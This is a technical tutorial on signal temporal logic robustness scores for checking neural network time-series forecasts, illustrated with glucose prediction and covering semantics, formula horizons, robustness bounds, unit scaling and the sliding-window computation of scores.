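# Signal temporal logic robustness scores for checking neural network time-series predictions

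## Forecasts as signals, and the logic used to state requirements on them

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a temperature, a vehicle's speed or a patient's blood glucose. A requirement like "glucose stays above 70 for the next 15 minutes" becomes an STL formula, and a computer can check any series of values against it. The check can return yes or no, and it can also return a robustness score, which is the margin by which the series meets or breaks the requirement. Computer scientists developed STL to test circuits and other physical systems, but its formulas apply to a series of values from any source, including a neural network's time-series predictions.

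### What a forecaster outputs

Here, a forecaster is a neural network that maps past values to predicted future values, and the forecast length is the number of future steps it predicts. Glucose prediction for people with type 1 diabetes, who depend on insulin from outside the body, is a convenient example because wearable sensors typically take a reading every five minutes and clinical consensus defines the thresholds. Glucose below 70 mg/dL counts as low and above 180 mg/dL as high (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026, *From Prediction to Practice*).

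*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasters that use up to 15 hours of history to predict the next hour on this task. One is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. It takes in 180 past steps and outputs 12 numbers, one for each five-minute step of the coming hour. Another is a transformer with 12 separate output heads, one per step. Despite their different architectures, both produce a short list of numbers in time order. In STL, such a list is a signal, which has one or more real values at each time step.

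Take an invented forecast of eight glucose values, five minutes apart, in mg/dL:

96, 88, 79, 73, 68, 74, 82, 91

Researchers usually judge a forecast like this by its average error once the real values are known. The most common measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and real values. Suppose the patient's real glucose values are 96, 88, 79, 73, 72, 74, 82, 91. The forecast is then exact except at the fifth value, where it predicts 68 instead of 72, and its RMSE is about 1.4. If the forecast were instead 4 too low only at the first value, it would have the same RMSE but would never fall below 70. A forecast that is 10 too high at every step has an RMSE of 10, about seven times as large, but still correctly predicts that glucose stays above 70.

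RMSE does not account for the threshold or for when the errors occur. Shuffling the errors among the time steps leaves RMSE unchanged, but it can change whether the forecast meets a requirement over time.

The same gap appears in clinical data. Namazi and Shakeri turned several forecasters into alarms for low glucose, setting each model's alarm cutoff to give roughly two false alarms per patient per day. In the largest of their four trials, with 67 test patients, a GRU, which is a recurrent network, had the lowest RMSE at 60 minutes, 24.1 mg/dL. Its alarms caught 79.3% of low-glucose episodes at least 15 minutes ahead. DLinear, a much simpler linear model, had an RMSE of 26.4 mg/dL but caught 85.5% at the same rate of false alarms. In the two trials that enrolled only children, the GRU had a lower RMSE than DLinear and also caught more episodes. A lower average error may well come with better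 warnings, but it doesn't guarantee them, because most readings fall outside low-glucose episodes and a model can achieve a low average error by predicting those less critical readings well.

### From linear temporal logic to STL

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. It expresses requirements over time by combining statements that are true or false at each position in a sequence with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". LTL can express that every request eventually gets an answer, but it has no direct way to express how soon in clock time, since "eventually" allows the answer to come at the next step or a million steps later.

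Ron Koymans's metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each operator, so a formula can require a response within five time units. This precision means that, over infinite timed sequences, no algorithm can determine for every MTL formula whether it is satisfiable. In *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (1996), Alur et al. banned intervals consisting of a single point, which rules out requirements like "exactly five units later", and showed that the resulting logic, MITL, is decidable. The ban hardly matters for forecasts, because checking one finite list of numbers against one formula is a far easier problem, and discrete-time versions of STL allow single-step windows.

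Both logics still assume that the signals have already been converted into true-or-false statements. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković removed that assumption in 2004 with STL, which allows inequalities on real-valued signals inside the formula. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, gives a typical circuit requirement: a signal's absolute value always stays below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, that absolute value drops below 1 within 600 time units and stays there for at least 300. *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL\*)* (Ghorbel and Prabhu, 2024) describes STL as a flavor of MTL, which is fair, since the numerical inequality is the main addition. That inequality also makes a graded score possible.

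### Grammar and Boolean meaning

The smallest part of an STL formula is a predicate, an inequality on the signal at one time step, such as x > 70. Larger formulas grow from predicates by a short grammar. In the discrete-time form that Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, use, with μ standing for any predicate, it reads:

φ ::= true | μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

A formula is "true", a predicate, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", or two formulas joined by "until" with a time window [a,b], where a and b are whole numbers of steps and 0 ≤ a ≤ b. The remaining operators are abbreviations. "Or" and "if … then" are defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way. "Eventually" is F[a,b]φ = true U[a,b] φ, and "always" is G[a,b]φ = ¬F[a,b]¬φ, which means that φ does not fail at any step in the window.

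Boolean satisfaction is the yes-or-no answer to whether a signal meets a formula at a given step k. A predicate holds at k if the inequality is true of the value there, and "not" and "and" have their ordinary meaning. The temporal operators look ahead from k:

- G[a,b]φ holds at k if φ holds at every step from k+a to k+b.
- F[a,b]φ holds at k if φ holds at one or more of those steps.
- φ U[a,b] ψ holds at k if ψ holds at some step k′ between k+a and k+b, and φ holds at every step from k up to, but not including, k′.

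We number the values in the example forecast from step 0. The requirement G[0,3](x > 70) then covers four readings, which span 15 minutes.

| Step k | Predicted glucose | Values in the window | G[0,3](x > 70) at k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 96, 88, 79, 73 | yes |
| 1 | 88 | 88, 79, 73, 68 | no |
| 2 | 79 | 79, 73, 68, 74 | no |
| 3 | 73 | 73, 68, 74, 82 | no |
| 4 | 68 | 68, 74, 82, 91 | no |
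| 5 | 74 | 74, 82, 91, ? | open |
| 6 | 82 | 82, 91, ?, ? | open |
| 7 | 91 | 91, ?, ?, ? | open |

At step 0 the answer is yes even though the forecast dips below 70 later on, because the dip lies just outside the window.

People misread "until" more often than any other operator. At step 3, F[0,3](x > 80) holds because glucose recovers to 82 three steps later. But (x > 70) U[0,3] (x > 80), "glucose stays above 70 until it passes 80", fails at the same step because glucose is at 68 before it recovers.

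Authors also disagree about the endpoints. The definition above requires φ to hold at step k itself, while Maler and Ničković use a strict "until", which requires φ only strictly between k and k′. At step 4 of the example, the value is 68, so the formula fails under the non-strict definition. It holds under the strict one, where φ is checked only on the value that follows, 74. Anyone who moves a formula from one tool to another should check which convention each tool follows.

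### Reading formulas in plain words

STL formulas look denser than they are, and most of them translate into one sentence. Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *mstlo*, a software library for STL monitoring, give this one for a temperature T, with time in minutes:

G[0,100]((T > 100) → F[0,5](T < 90))

This formula means that whenever the temperature exceeds 100 degrees in the next 100 minutes, it falls back below 90 within five minutes. If the temperature never exceeds 100, the formula holds automatically.

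A formula in *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate* (2026) puts one temporal operator inside another, over a signal with two values per step:

(x₁ ≤ 0) U[0,5] G[0,2](x₂ ≥ 2)

The first value stays at or below zero until, at most five steps from now, the second value reaches 2 or more and remains there for three steps. The window [0,2] contains three steps because it includes both endpoints.

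The clinical definition of a low-glucose event also fits the pattern. Namazi and Shakeri count an event when three consecutive five-minute readings are below 70. Over an hour's forecast of 12 values, that becomes:

F[0,9] G[0,2](x < 70)

The formula F[0,9] G[0,2](x < 70) requires three readings in a row below 70 somewhere in the coming hour. The example forecast doesn't satisfy it, because only one reading, the 68, is below 70, but that reading breaks G[0,3](x > 70) at four different steps. Which formula to use is a medical question. Swapping the operators also changes the meaning. G[0,9] F[0,2](x < 70) requires each of the next ten steps to have a low reading or be followed by one within two steps, which describes a patient in serious trouble for the whole hour. Ye and colleagues, who train language models to translate English and Chinese requirements into STL, warn that small errors in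 operator structure, intervals or thresholds can change what a formula means.

### The formula horizon

The last three rows of the table are open because the forecast ends too early. How far ahead a formula looks is its formula horizon, which other authors call formula length or temporal depth. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, compute it from the structure of the formula alone. Writing L(φ) for the horizon of φ:

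- L(true) = L(μ) = 0
- L(¬φ) = L(φ)
- L(φ ∧ ψ) = max(L(φ), L(ψ))
- L(φ U[a,b] ψ) = b + max(L(φ), L(ψ))

"Always" and "eventually" over [a,b] therefore each add b to the horizon of the formula inside them. *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) describes the horizon as the maximum sum of all nested upper bounds. The horizon of G[0,3](x > 70) is 3. The horizon of the temperature formula is 100 + 5 = 105 minutes, and that of the low-glucose event is 9 + 2 = 11 steps, so a 12-value forecast is just long enough to decide the event at step 0.

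In general, a forecast of N values, numbered from 0, determines whether a formula φ holds at step k whenever k + L(φ) ≤ N − 1. With eight values and a horizon of 3, the formula can be evaluated at steps 0 to 4. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. For example, one value at or below 70 makes G[0,3](x > 70) false, whatever values follow. *RTAMT* (2020), which presents another monitoring tool, describes the horizon as an upper bound on the depth a formula needs. For instance, G[0,100](x > 70 ∨ x ≤ 70) has a computed horizon of 100, although it is true of every signal and requires no data.

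Without a forecaster, a monitor has to wait for all the values within the formula's horizon. *RTAMT* postpones the evaluation from time t to the end of the horizon. A low-glucose warning would then come after the event. A forecaster avoids this delay by predicting the missing values. Lindemann and colleagues append the predicted values to the readings observed so far and evaluate the formula on the combined signal. If a formula starts to apply at time τ₀ and the present is time t, the forecaster has to predict τ₀ + L(φ) − t further steps. For example, if G[0,3](x > 70) started to apply two steps ago, the forecaster has to predict one more value.

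All of this relies on bounded windows. Without an upper bound, "always above 70" has no horizon, and a finite forecast can refute it but never confirm it, because the next value might be 69. Thomsen and colleagues leave unbounded operators out of their library partly because a monitor that waits for the full horizon would never return a verdict. Maler and Ničković instead adopt a convention for the end of the signal. They count "until" as failed unless its second part comes true before the signal ends, which makes "always" succeed if its condition has held until then. The verdict then depends on where the forecast stops. In the example, an unbounded "always above 70" succeeds on the first four values but fails on the full eight.

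### The forecast, the real future and disturbed inputs

Once a forecast covers the horizon, whether it satisfies the formula can be calculated from the forecast values, without considering the network's training or the patient's condition. A forecast that violates the formula may still be accurate. If glucose is about to fall below 70, an accurate forecast violates the requirement, which makes it useful as a warning. But a violation does indicate a fault in the network when the formula expresses something that any sensible forecast should respect, such as a physical limit on how fast glucose can change.

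A forecast can satisfy the formula even if the real future does not. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) considers every possible continuation of a partly observed signal, and leaves the verdict open as long as some would satisfy the formula and others would violate it. A forecaster predicts only one continuation, which may be wrong. Lindemann and colleagues therefore ask whether the real signal satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability chosen in advance. They point out that single predicted values cannot answer this because they include no information about their uncertainty. For example, the simplest baseline that Jeffries and colleagues test repeats the last observed reading at every future step. If that reading is 96, the forecast satisfies G[0,3](x > 70) however fast the patient's glucose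 is falling. Drawing conclusions about the real signal from a forecast requires evidence about past errors, which conformal prediction uses.

One can also ask whether the forecast would still satisfy the formula after any change to the input readings up to a stated size. This matters in practice because glucose sensors are noisy. Running the network once is not enough to check this, because the question covers a whole region of inputs.

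If a network's forecasts meet a requirement for every disturbed input, its forecast for the actual input meets it too, but neither result shows much about the patient. A network that always outputs 120 mg/dL meets G[0,3](x > 70) under any disturbance, even on a night when the patient's glucose drops to 50 mg/dL.

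## How a formula turns a forecast into one number

Two forecasts with lowest values of 71 and 150 mg/dL both satisfy G[0,3](x > 70), but an error of 2 mg/dL could make only the first violate it. The robustness score distinguishes between them. It is positive for a signal that meets the requirement and negative for one that violates it. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, defined robustness as a distance between signals and gave recursive rules for estimating it. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, simplified the rules, and recent work such as *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still uses their version.

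### One rule for each part of the grammar

For a given signal, let xₖ be its value at step k and ρ(φ, k) the score of formula φ at that step. The rules are:

- ρ(true, k) = +∞
- ρ(x > c, k) = xₖ − c, and ρ(x < c, k) = c − xₖ
- ρ(¬φ, k) = −ρ(φ, k)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, k) = min(ρ(φ, k), ρ(ψ, k))
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, k) = max(ρ(φ, k), ρ(ψ, k))
- ρ(φ → ψ, k) = max(−ρ(φ, k), ρ(ψ, k))
- ρ(G[a,b]φ, k) = the minimum of ρ(φ, k′) over the steps k′ from k+a to k+b
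- ρ(F[a,b]φ, k) = the maximum of ρ(φ, k′) over the same steps
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, k) = the maximum, over k′ from k+a to k+b, of min(ρ(ψ, k′), m(k′)), where m(k′) is the smallest ρ(φ, k″) over the steps k″ from k up to, but not including, k′

When k′ = k, there are no earlier steps, and m(k′) is +∞. A predicate can also apply a function f to the value or values at a step, and the margin of f(x) > 0 is then f(xₖ).

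In the example forecast (96, 88, 79, 73, 68, 74, 82, 91), the margins of x > 70 at the first four steps are 26, 18, 9 and 3. At step 0, G[0,3](x > 70) therefore scores 3, the smallest margin, and F[0,3](x > 70) scores 26, the largest. Repeating the calculation from each later step gives a sequence of scores.

Each rule follows from what its operator means. A reading of 73 satisfies x > 70 by 3, so it violates the negation by 3. An "and" fails if either part fails, so its score is that of the part with the smaller margin. If both parts fail, the minimum is the score of the worse failure, because fixing only the milder one would leave the conjunction false. An "or" needs only one part to hold, so its score is the higher of the two. "Always" is an "and" over all the steps in its window and "eventually" is an "or" over them, which is why they use the minimum and the maximum. The minimum depends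 only on the worst step, so some authors prefer averages.

"Until" combines both. For each step k′ at which the second part might come true, the rule takes the weakest point of the whole story: the margin of ψ at k′ or the smallest margin of φ before it. It then chooses the k′ with the best result. Here is (x > 70) U[0,3] (x > 80) at step 3 of the forecast:

| k′ | Predicted glucose | Margin of x > 80 at k′ | Smallest margin of x > 70 before k′ | Smaller of the two |
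|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 | −7 | +∞ | −7 |
| 4 | 68 | −12 | 3 | −12 |
| 5 | 74 | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| 6 | 82 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The score is −2. The 68 at step 4 sets it, and raising that one reading to just above 70 would satisfy the formula.

The same rules apply to nested formulas. For an eight-value forecast, the low-glucose event of three readings in a row below 70 is written F[0,5] G[0,2](x < 70). Each group of three consecutive readings gets the minimum of its margins, and the formula gets the highest group score. The highest-scoring group is 73, 68, 74, with margins −3, 2 and −4, so the formula scores −4. Lowering those three readings by slightly more than 4 would create an event.

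Sign change, minimum and maximum also follow the same rules for combining as "not", "and" and "or". The negative of a minimum is the maximum of the negatives, just as "not always φ" means "eventually not φ". Fainekos and Pappas prove that the score stays the same when every negation is moved inward until it applies directly to a predicate, and *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (2026) uses this result to simplify formulas before processing them.

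The Boolean rule and the score rule for "until" must agree on whether φ has to hold at the endpoint k′. In Donzé and Maler's definitions, the Boolean rule requires φ at k′ and the score rule does not. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) has the opposite mismatch, with φ required at k′ by the score rule but not by the Boolean rule. Both works deal with continuous time, where the two versions give the same score if the margins vary continuously and the window begins after the current moment. If the window includes the current moment, or if readings come only every five minutes, the choice can reverse the sign. An example is (x > 70) U[0,3] (x < 70), "above 70 until it is below 70", at step 1 of the forecast. If φ need not hold at k′, the score is 2, because glucose stays above 70 by at least 3 and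 then drops 2 below it. If φ must hold at k′, a single reading would have to be both above and below 70, and the score is −2. A program that applied Donzé and Maler's two definitions unchanged to this sampled data would return a verdict of no and a score of 2.

### Why the sign agrees with the verdict

Donzé and Maler write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. When each predicate contributes one of these values instead of its margin, the rules above reproduce Boolean satisfaction exactly. At step 0 of the forecast, G[0,3](x > 70) is the minimum of +1, +1, +1 and +1, which is +1. At step 1 the window includes the 68, so the minimum is −1.

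Writing the Boolean rules this way gives a short proof that the sign of the score matches the verdict, as long as no margin is zero. Replacing numbers by their signs never reverses their order, so the sign of a minimum is the minimum of the signs, and likewise for a maximum. Negating a number also flips its sign. Applying the rules to the signs of the margins, which gives the Boolean verdict, therefore gives the same result as applying them to the margins themselves and taking the sign of the score. The argument applies to each operator in turn, so it covers formulas of any depth.

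### How much change a verdict survives

If a formula's score r is not zero, the verdict stays the same if every predicate's margin changes by less than |r| at every step. Donzé and Maler state this as a theorem and credit it to Fainekos and Pappas.

To see why, suppose each margin moves by less than d. Negating a number does not affect how far it moves. The minimum of several numbers also moves by less than d, because none of them can end up d or more below the old minimum, and the one that was smallest ends up less than d above it. A similar argument works for a maximum. A score on a finite forecast is computed from the margins using a finite number of these operations, so it also moves by less than d. If d = |r|, the score cannot reach zero or change sign.

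For G[0,3](x > 70) at step 0, the score of 3 means that the verdict stands as long as the error in each of the four readings is below 3, even if all four are wrong at once, in any mix of directions. The bound is tight, because lowering 73 to 70 breaks the requirement. A larger error may not change the verdict, though. For example, the first reading could drop by 20, from 96 to 76, and the requirement would still hold.

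The theorem is about margins, which change by the same amount as the signal only for some predicates. For x > 70, a change of 2 in the reading changes the margin by 2. Rewriting the requirement as 10x > 700 leaves every Boolean verdict the same, but the margins at the first four steps become 260, 180, 90 and 30, and the formula's score becomes 30. The fourth reading is still only 3 mg/dL above the threshold. *Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Nenzi (2019), states the property for signal values: any signal that differs from the original by less than the score gets the same verdict. This is correct for x > 70, but the slides allow predicates with any function f, and 10x − 700 > 0 is a counterexample.

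If changing the signal's values by 1 changes f by at most L, dividing the score r by L corrects it. The verdict stays the same as long as the values change by less than |r|/L. For 10x > 700, L is 10, so the score of 30 becomes the correct 3. A limit on how much glucose may change between readings needs the same correction. It applies to the difference between consecutive readings, treated as a second signal, which must stay within 12 mg/dL in either direction. The largest differences in the forecast are 9, so the score is 3. But two neighboring readings can err in opposite directions, which changes their difference by twice the error. L is therefore 2, and the verdict stays the same if the readings change by less than 1.5.

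Some predicates have no natural scale. In *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, Meng and Fan (2023) test whether a robot's coordinate lies in an interval by multiplying its distances to the two ends. For glucose between 70 and 180, the same method gives a reading of 73 a score of 3 × 107 = 321, in squared units. The sign is right, but 321 does not measure room for error. Writing the requirement as (x > 70) ∧ (x < 180) gives the same pass/fail results and a score of 3, the distance to the nearer limit.

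### Distance to violation

Fainekos and Pappas define robustness as a tolerance. They treat each signal as a point in a space where the distance between two signals is their largest difference at any step. A formula divides this space into signals that satisfy it and signals that violate it. The robustness degree of a satisfying signal is its distance to the set of violating signals, and that of a violating signal is minus its distance to the satisfying set. On a plot, the absolute value of this degree is the half-width of the widest tube around the forecast in which every signal gets the same verdict.

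This quantity is useful when forecast errors are a concern, and it does not depend on how the formula is written. However, it is slow to compute directly. Fainekos and Pappas describe a method for finite signals that goes through every possible pattern of true and false predicates over the steps, but they say it has no significant practical interest. With two predicates and a 12-step forecast, there are 2²⁴ patterns, or about 16.8 million.

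Fainekos and Pappas therefore also define a recursive estimate, which uses sign changes, minima and maxima. Its margins measure how far the value lies from the edge of the region where the predicate holds. They prove that the estimate is never larger in absolute value than the true degree. Donzé and Maler call their own score a simple reformulation of this, but they use f(x) as the margin instead of the distance. The two margins agree for x > 70. If the same condition is written as 10x > 700, a reading of 73 has a margin of 3 under Fainekos and Pappas's definition and 30 under Donzé and Maler's. The recursive score is guaranteed not to overstate the true distance only if the margins measure distance.

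Even then, the score can understate it. Suppose a reading is 100 and the requirement, a rescaled version of an example by Fainekos and Pappas, is

(90 < x < 120) ∨ (80 < x < 110)

The reading is 10 away from the nearest limit in each part, so both parts and the whole formula score 10. But the two ranges together cover everything from 80 to 120, so the reading would have to move by 20 to violate the requirement. Writing the requirement as 80 < x < 120 gives a score of 20. The scores differ because a change must break both parts to break an "or", while the maximum is taken over scores calculated separately for each part. Here the smallest change that breaks the first part is a fall to 90, which still satisfies the second part.

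The gap between the score and the true distance to violation can be infinite. The formula G[0,3](x > 70 ∨ x ≤ 70) scores 3 on the example forecast, but its true distance is infinite because no disturbance can make the forecast violate it. "Eventually" and "until" can also cause gaps because they too take a maximum.

An understated score for a satisfied formula is cautious, because the forecast can tolerate at least as much error as the score indicates. An understated score for a violated formula can mislead, because a small negative score does not guarantee that a small correction would satisfy the formula. For example, no reading can satisfy (x > 70) ∧ (x < 60), yet a reading of 65 scores only −5, which looks like a near miss.

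Fainekos and Pappas's recursive estimate equals the true degree for many monitoring formulas. They prove this for signals that satisfy a formula containing only predicates, "and" and "always", with any negations applied directly to predicates. They also prove it for signals that violate a formula containing only "or" and "eventually". The first result covers the score of 3 for G[0,3](x > 70), so 3 is the forecast's exact distance to violation.

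### When the score is exactly zero

If the lowest of four predicted readings is exactly 70, then G[0,3](x > 70) is false and G[0,3](x ≥ 70) is true. Both score 0, because the margin x − 70 is the same for a strict and a non-strict inequality. Fainekos and Pappas therefore claim that a positive score implies satisfaction and a negative score implies violation, but make no claim about a score of zero.

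Other authors choose a convention for a score of zero, but their choices differ. *TLINet* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024), whose neural network learns STL formulas from data, counts zero as a violation. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025), which uses STL to classify time series, counts it as satisfaction. Donzé and Maler also treat the sign of zero as +1.

Li and colleagues' choice is consistent within their logic, which has only strict inequalities and no negation, so a signal satisfies a formula exactly when the score is positive. In a logic with negation, neither counting zero as satisfaction nor counting it as violation is right for every formula. At a reading of 70, x ≥ 70 and its negation both score 0, since −0 = 0, so the first convention makes both true and the second makes both false.

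Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic*, say that when the score is zero, the formula may be true or false, but arbitrarily small changes to the signal will reverse the verdict. This is usually true, with one kind of exception. If the signal stays at 70, the formula G[0,3](x ≥ 70 ∨ x ≤ 70) scores 0, but no change to the signal can make it false.

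An unrounded network output will rarely exactly equal a threshold, but rounding forecasts to whole mg/dL makes ties common enough to matter. It is safest to compute the Boolean verdict separately whenever the score is zero.

### Comparing glucose with insulin

So far every margin has been in mg/dL. A requirement can also involve several signals, such as glucose and the amount of insulin still active in the body from earlier doses:

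G[0,3]((x > 70) ∧ (u < 5))

Here u is active insulin, measured in units. Suppose its predicted values are 4.9, 4.7, 4.4 and 4.2, so its smallest margin is 0.1. The smallest glucose margin is still 3. The rule for "and" takes the minimum of 3 mg/dL and 0.1 units of insulin, so the formula's score is 0.1, with no clear unit.

Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, point out that a score mixing units in this way has no direct physical interpretation. Their logic is more expressive than STL but inherits this problem. They suggest normalizing signals and thresholds by known operating bounds so that every margin is unitless.

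Normalizing makes the comparison possible, but the result depends on the scales chosen. The table below assumes a glucose range of 360 mg/dL and an insulin range of 10 units. For the last row, it assumes that errors of up to 15 mg/dL for glucose and 1 unit for insulin are tolerable.

| Scaling | Glucose margin | Insulin margin | Score | Limit that decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mg/dL and units | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | insulin |
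| mg/dL and thousandths of a unit | 3 | 100 | 3 | glucose |
| Divided by range | 0.0083 | 0.01 | 0.0083 | glucose |
| Divided by tolerance | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | insulin |

The verdict is yes in every row, because dividing a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign. But the division changes which limit decides the score, and this changes how forecasts rank. For example, suppose a second forecast has smallest margins of 1 mg/dL and 0.5 units. In the original units it scores 0.5, so it looks safer than the first forecast, which scores 0.1. When each margin is divided by its tolerance, the second forecast scores 0.067 and looks less safe than the first.

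Dividing by tolerance makes the score easy to interpret. A score of 0.1 means that the verdict stays the same for any errors smaller than a tenth of the stated tolerances, which here is 1.5 mg/dL for glucose and 0.1 units for insulin, even if both occur together. A range is easier to find, but it may have little to do with the expected errors. A sensor that can report very high glucose values has a wide range, and dividing by that range shrinks the margin at the low end too.

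A third option is to convert margins into time. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) divides distances between ships by their maximum speed and differences in speed by their maximum acceleration. The result approximates how long the ships would need to break or meet a rule in the worst case. If glucose could fall by at most 3 mg/dL per minute, a margin of 3 mg/dL would correspond to one minute.

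Mixed scales also cause trouble in an "or". Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, discuss a car that must be going faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment, the score is the larger of 4,000 minus the engine speed and the car's speed minus 20. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, the score is at least 1,000, and no ordinary change in the car's speed affects it. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would raise that 1,000 to 60,000. Zhang and colleagues look for faults by searching for inputs that lower the score, so a signal that is masked, as the car's speed is here, cannot guide the search. Their algorithm avoids combining the two scores by choosing which part of the formula to work on, and it learns from the progress it makes on each.

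*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2023) scales the score to between 0 and 1 for a similar search and assigns 0 to every violation. That suits a search that can stop at the first violation. In a glucose monitor, a predicted dip to 69 would get the same score as one to 40.

Yes-or-no conditions have no physical margin, so someone has to choose one. Suppose glucose must stay above 70 and the insulin pump must stay connected, and the forecast meets both conditions, with a lowest glucose value of 73. Cairoli and colleagues describe +∞ for true and −∞ for false as a common choice, which gives the formula a score of 3. Using +1 and −1 would give a score of 1. Meng and Fan subtract 0.5 from an indicator that is 0 or 1, which would give 0.5. With infinite margins, the score equals the glucose margin if the pump stays connected and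 −∞ if it doesn't.

Limits that share a unit may still need different weights. If glucose must stay between 70 and 180, steady forecasts of 73 and 177 both score 3. Few clinicians would find them equally worrying, since low glucose is the more immediate danger.

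## Computing a score at every time step

A monitor usually needs a score for every step of the forecast. Nested formulas also require scores at many steps, because an outer "always" takes the minimum of the inner formula's scores and an outer "eventually" takes the maximum. The standard method therefore computes a score trace, which is the sequence of scores at successive steps, for each part of the formula.

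### From the predicates up

The parts of a formula form a tree, with the predicates as its leaves and the whole formula at its root. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) describes an algorithm that starts at the leaves, where it turns the signal into one trace of margins per predicate. The algorithm then works up the tree, applying each operator to the complete traces from the level below. For an "and", it takes the smaller of the two traces' values at every step. For G[0,3], it slides a four-step window along one trace and records the minimum at each position.

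For G[0,3](x > 70) and the example forecast, there are only two traces:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted glucose | 96 | 88 | 79 | 73 | 68 | 74 | 82 | 91 |
| x > 70 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| G[0,3](x > 70) | 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | open | open | open |

A nested formula takes more traces. Consider

G[0,3]((x < 75) → F[0,2](x > 80))

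This formula means that whenever glucose is below 75 in the next 15 minutes, it rises above 80 within the following 10 minutes. Its horizon is 3 + 2 = 5 steps, so eight values are enough to score it at steps 0, 1 and 2.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted glucose | 96 | 88 | 79 | 73 | 68 | 74 | 82 | 91 |
| x < 75 | −21 | −13 | −4 | 2 | 7 | 1 | −7 | −16 |
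| x > 80 | 16 | 8 | −1 | −7 | −12 | −6 | 2 | 11 |
| F[0,2](x > 80) | 16 | 8 | −1 | −6 | 2 | 11 | open | open |
| (x < 75) → F[0,2](x > 80) | 21 | 13 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 11 | open | open |
| Whole formula | −2 | −2 | −2 | open | open | open | open | open |

The implication's score is the larger of the "eventually" score and the negative of the x < 75 margin. The implication fails only at step 3, where glucose is 73 and the next two readings are 68 and 74. Step 4 has a lower reading, 68, but passes because glucose reaches 82 two steps later.

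Storing the traces avoids repeated work. A program that scored steps 0, 1 and 2 separately would evaluate the implication 12 times, although only six different steps are involved. Deeper nesting increases the repetition. Scoring G[0,11] F[0,11](x > 80) at one step by direct recursion takes 144 predicate evaluations, but the score depends on only 23 readings.

Nested windows multiply the number of recursive calls unless the program stores earlier results. This casts doubt on a running time given in *GradSTL* by Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), who generate an STL evaluator automatically from a formally verified specification. They state that the evaluator's running time grows only with the signal length multiplied by the formula size, because every recursive call shortens either the remaining signal or the formula. That proves that the recursion ends, but it doesn't limit the number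 of calls.

### One dip, several negative scores

The four negative scores of G[0,3](x > 70) all come from the single reading of 68, which is the lowest value in the windows that begin at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. With an hour-long window of 12 readings, the same dip could produce 12 negative scores. The number of negative steps therefore depends on the window length as well as the patient.

Counting unbroken runs of negative scores can still merge separate events. If a longer forecast had separate low readings at steps 4 and 8, the first would make the scores at steps 1 to 4 negative and the second those at steps 5 to 8, which would look like one long violation. It is safer to count events lower in the tree, in the trace for x > 70, where each run of negative margins is one dip. For the clinical event of three consecutive readings below 70, each run of positive scores in the trace for G[0,2](x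 < 70) is one event.

The trace also doesn't show which reading determines each score. Both example formulas score −2 at step 1, but the first score comes from the 68 at step 4 and the second from the 73 at step 3. A program can find the reading by working down the tree, following the branch that gave the minimum or maximum at each node.

### Finding the minimum of every window

"Always" can be computed by searching each window for its minimum from scratch, which takes w − 1 comparisons for a window of w values. But neighboring windows differ by only one value at each end. Lemire's *Streaming Maximum-Minimum Filter Using No More than Three Comparisons per Element* uses this overlap to process each value in roughly constant time, whatever the window length. Donzé and colleagues adapted the method to STL.

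The algorithm keeps a double-ended queue, a list that allows removal at both ends. The queue holds only the steps that could still be the minimum of some window. For each new margin, the algorithm does the following:

1. It removes steps from the back of the queue as long as their margins are at least as large as the new one. The new value is no higher and will stay in the window longer, so those steps can never again be needed.
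2. It adds the new step at the back.
3. It removes the step at the front if that step has left the window.
4. Once it has seen a full window, it outputs the margin at the front, which is the minimum.

On the margins of x > 70, with a window of four, it proceeds like this:

| New step | Margin | Margins in the queue afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | |
| 1 | 18 | 18 | |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | |
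| 3 | 3 | 3 | score at step 0: 3 |
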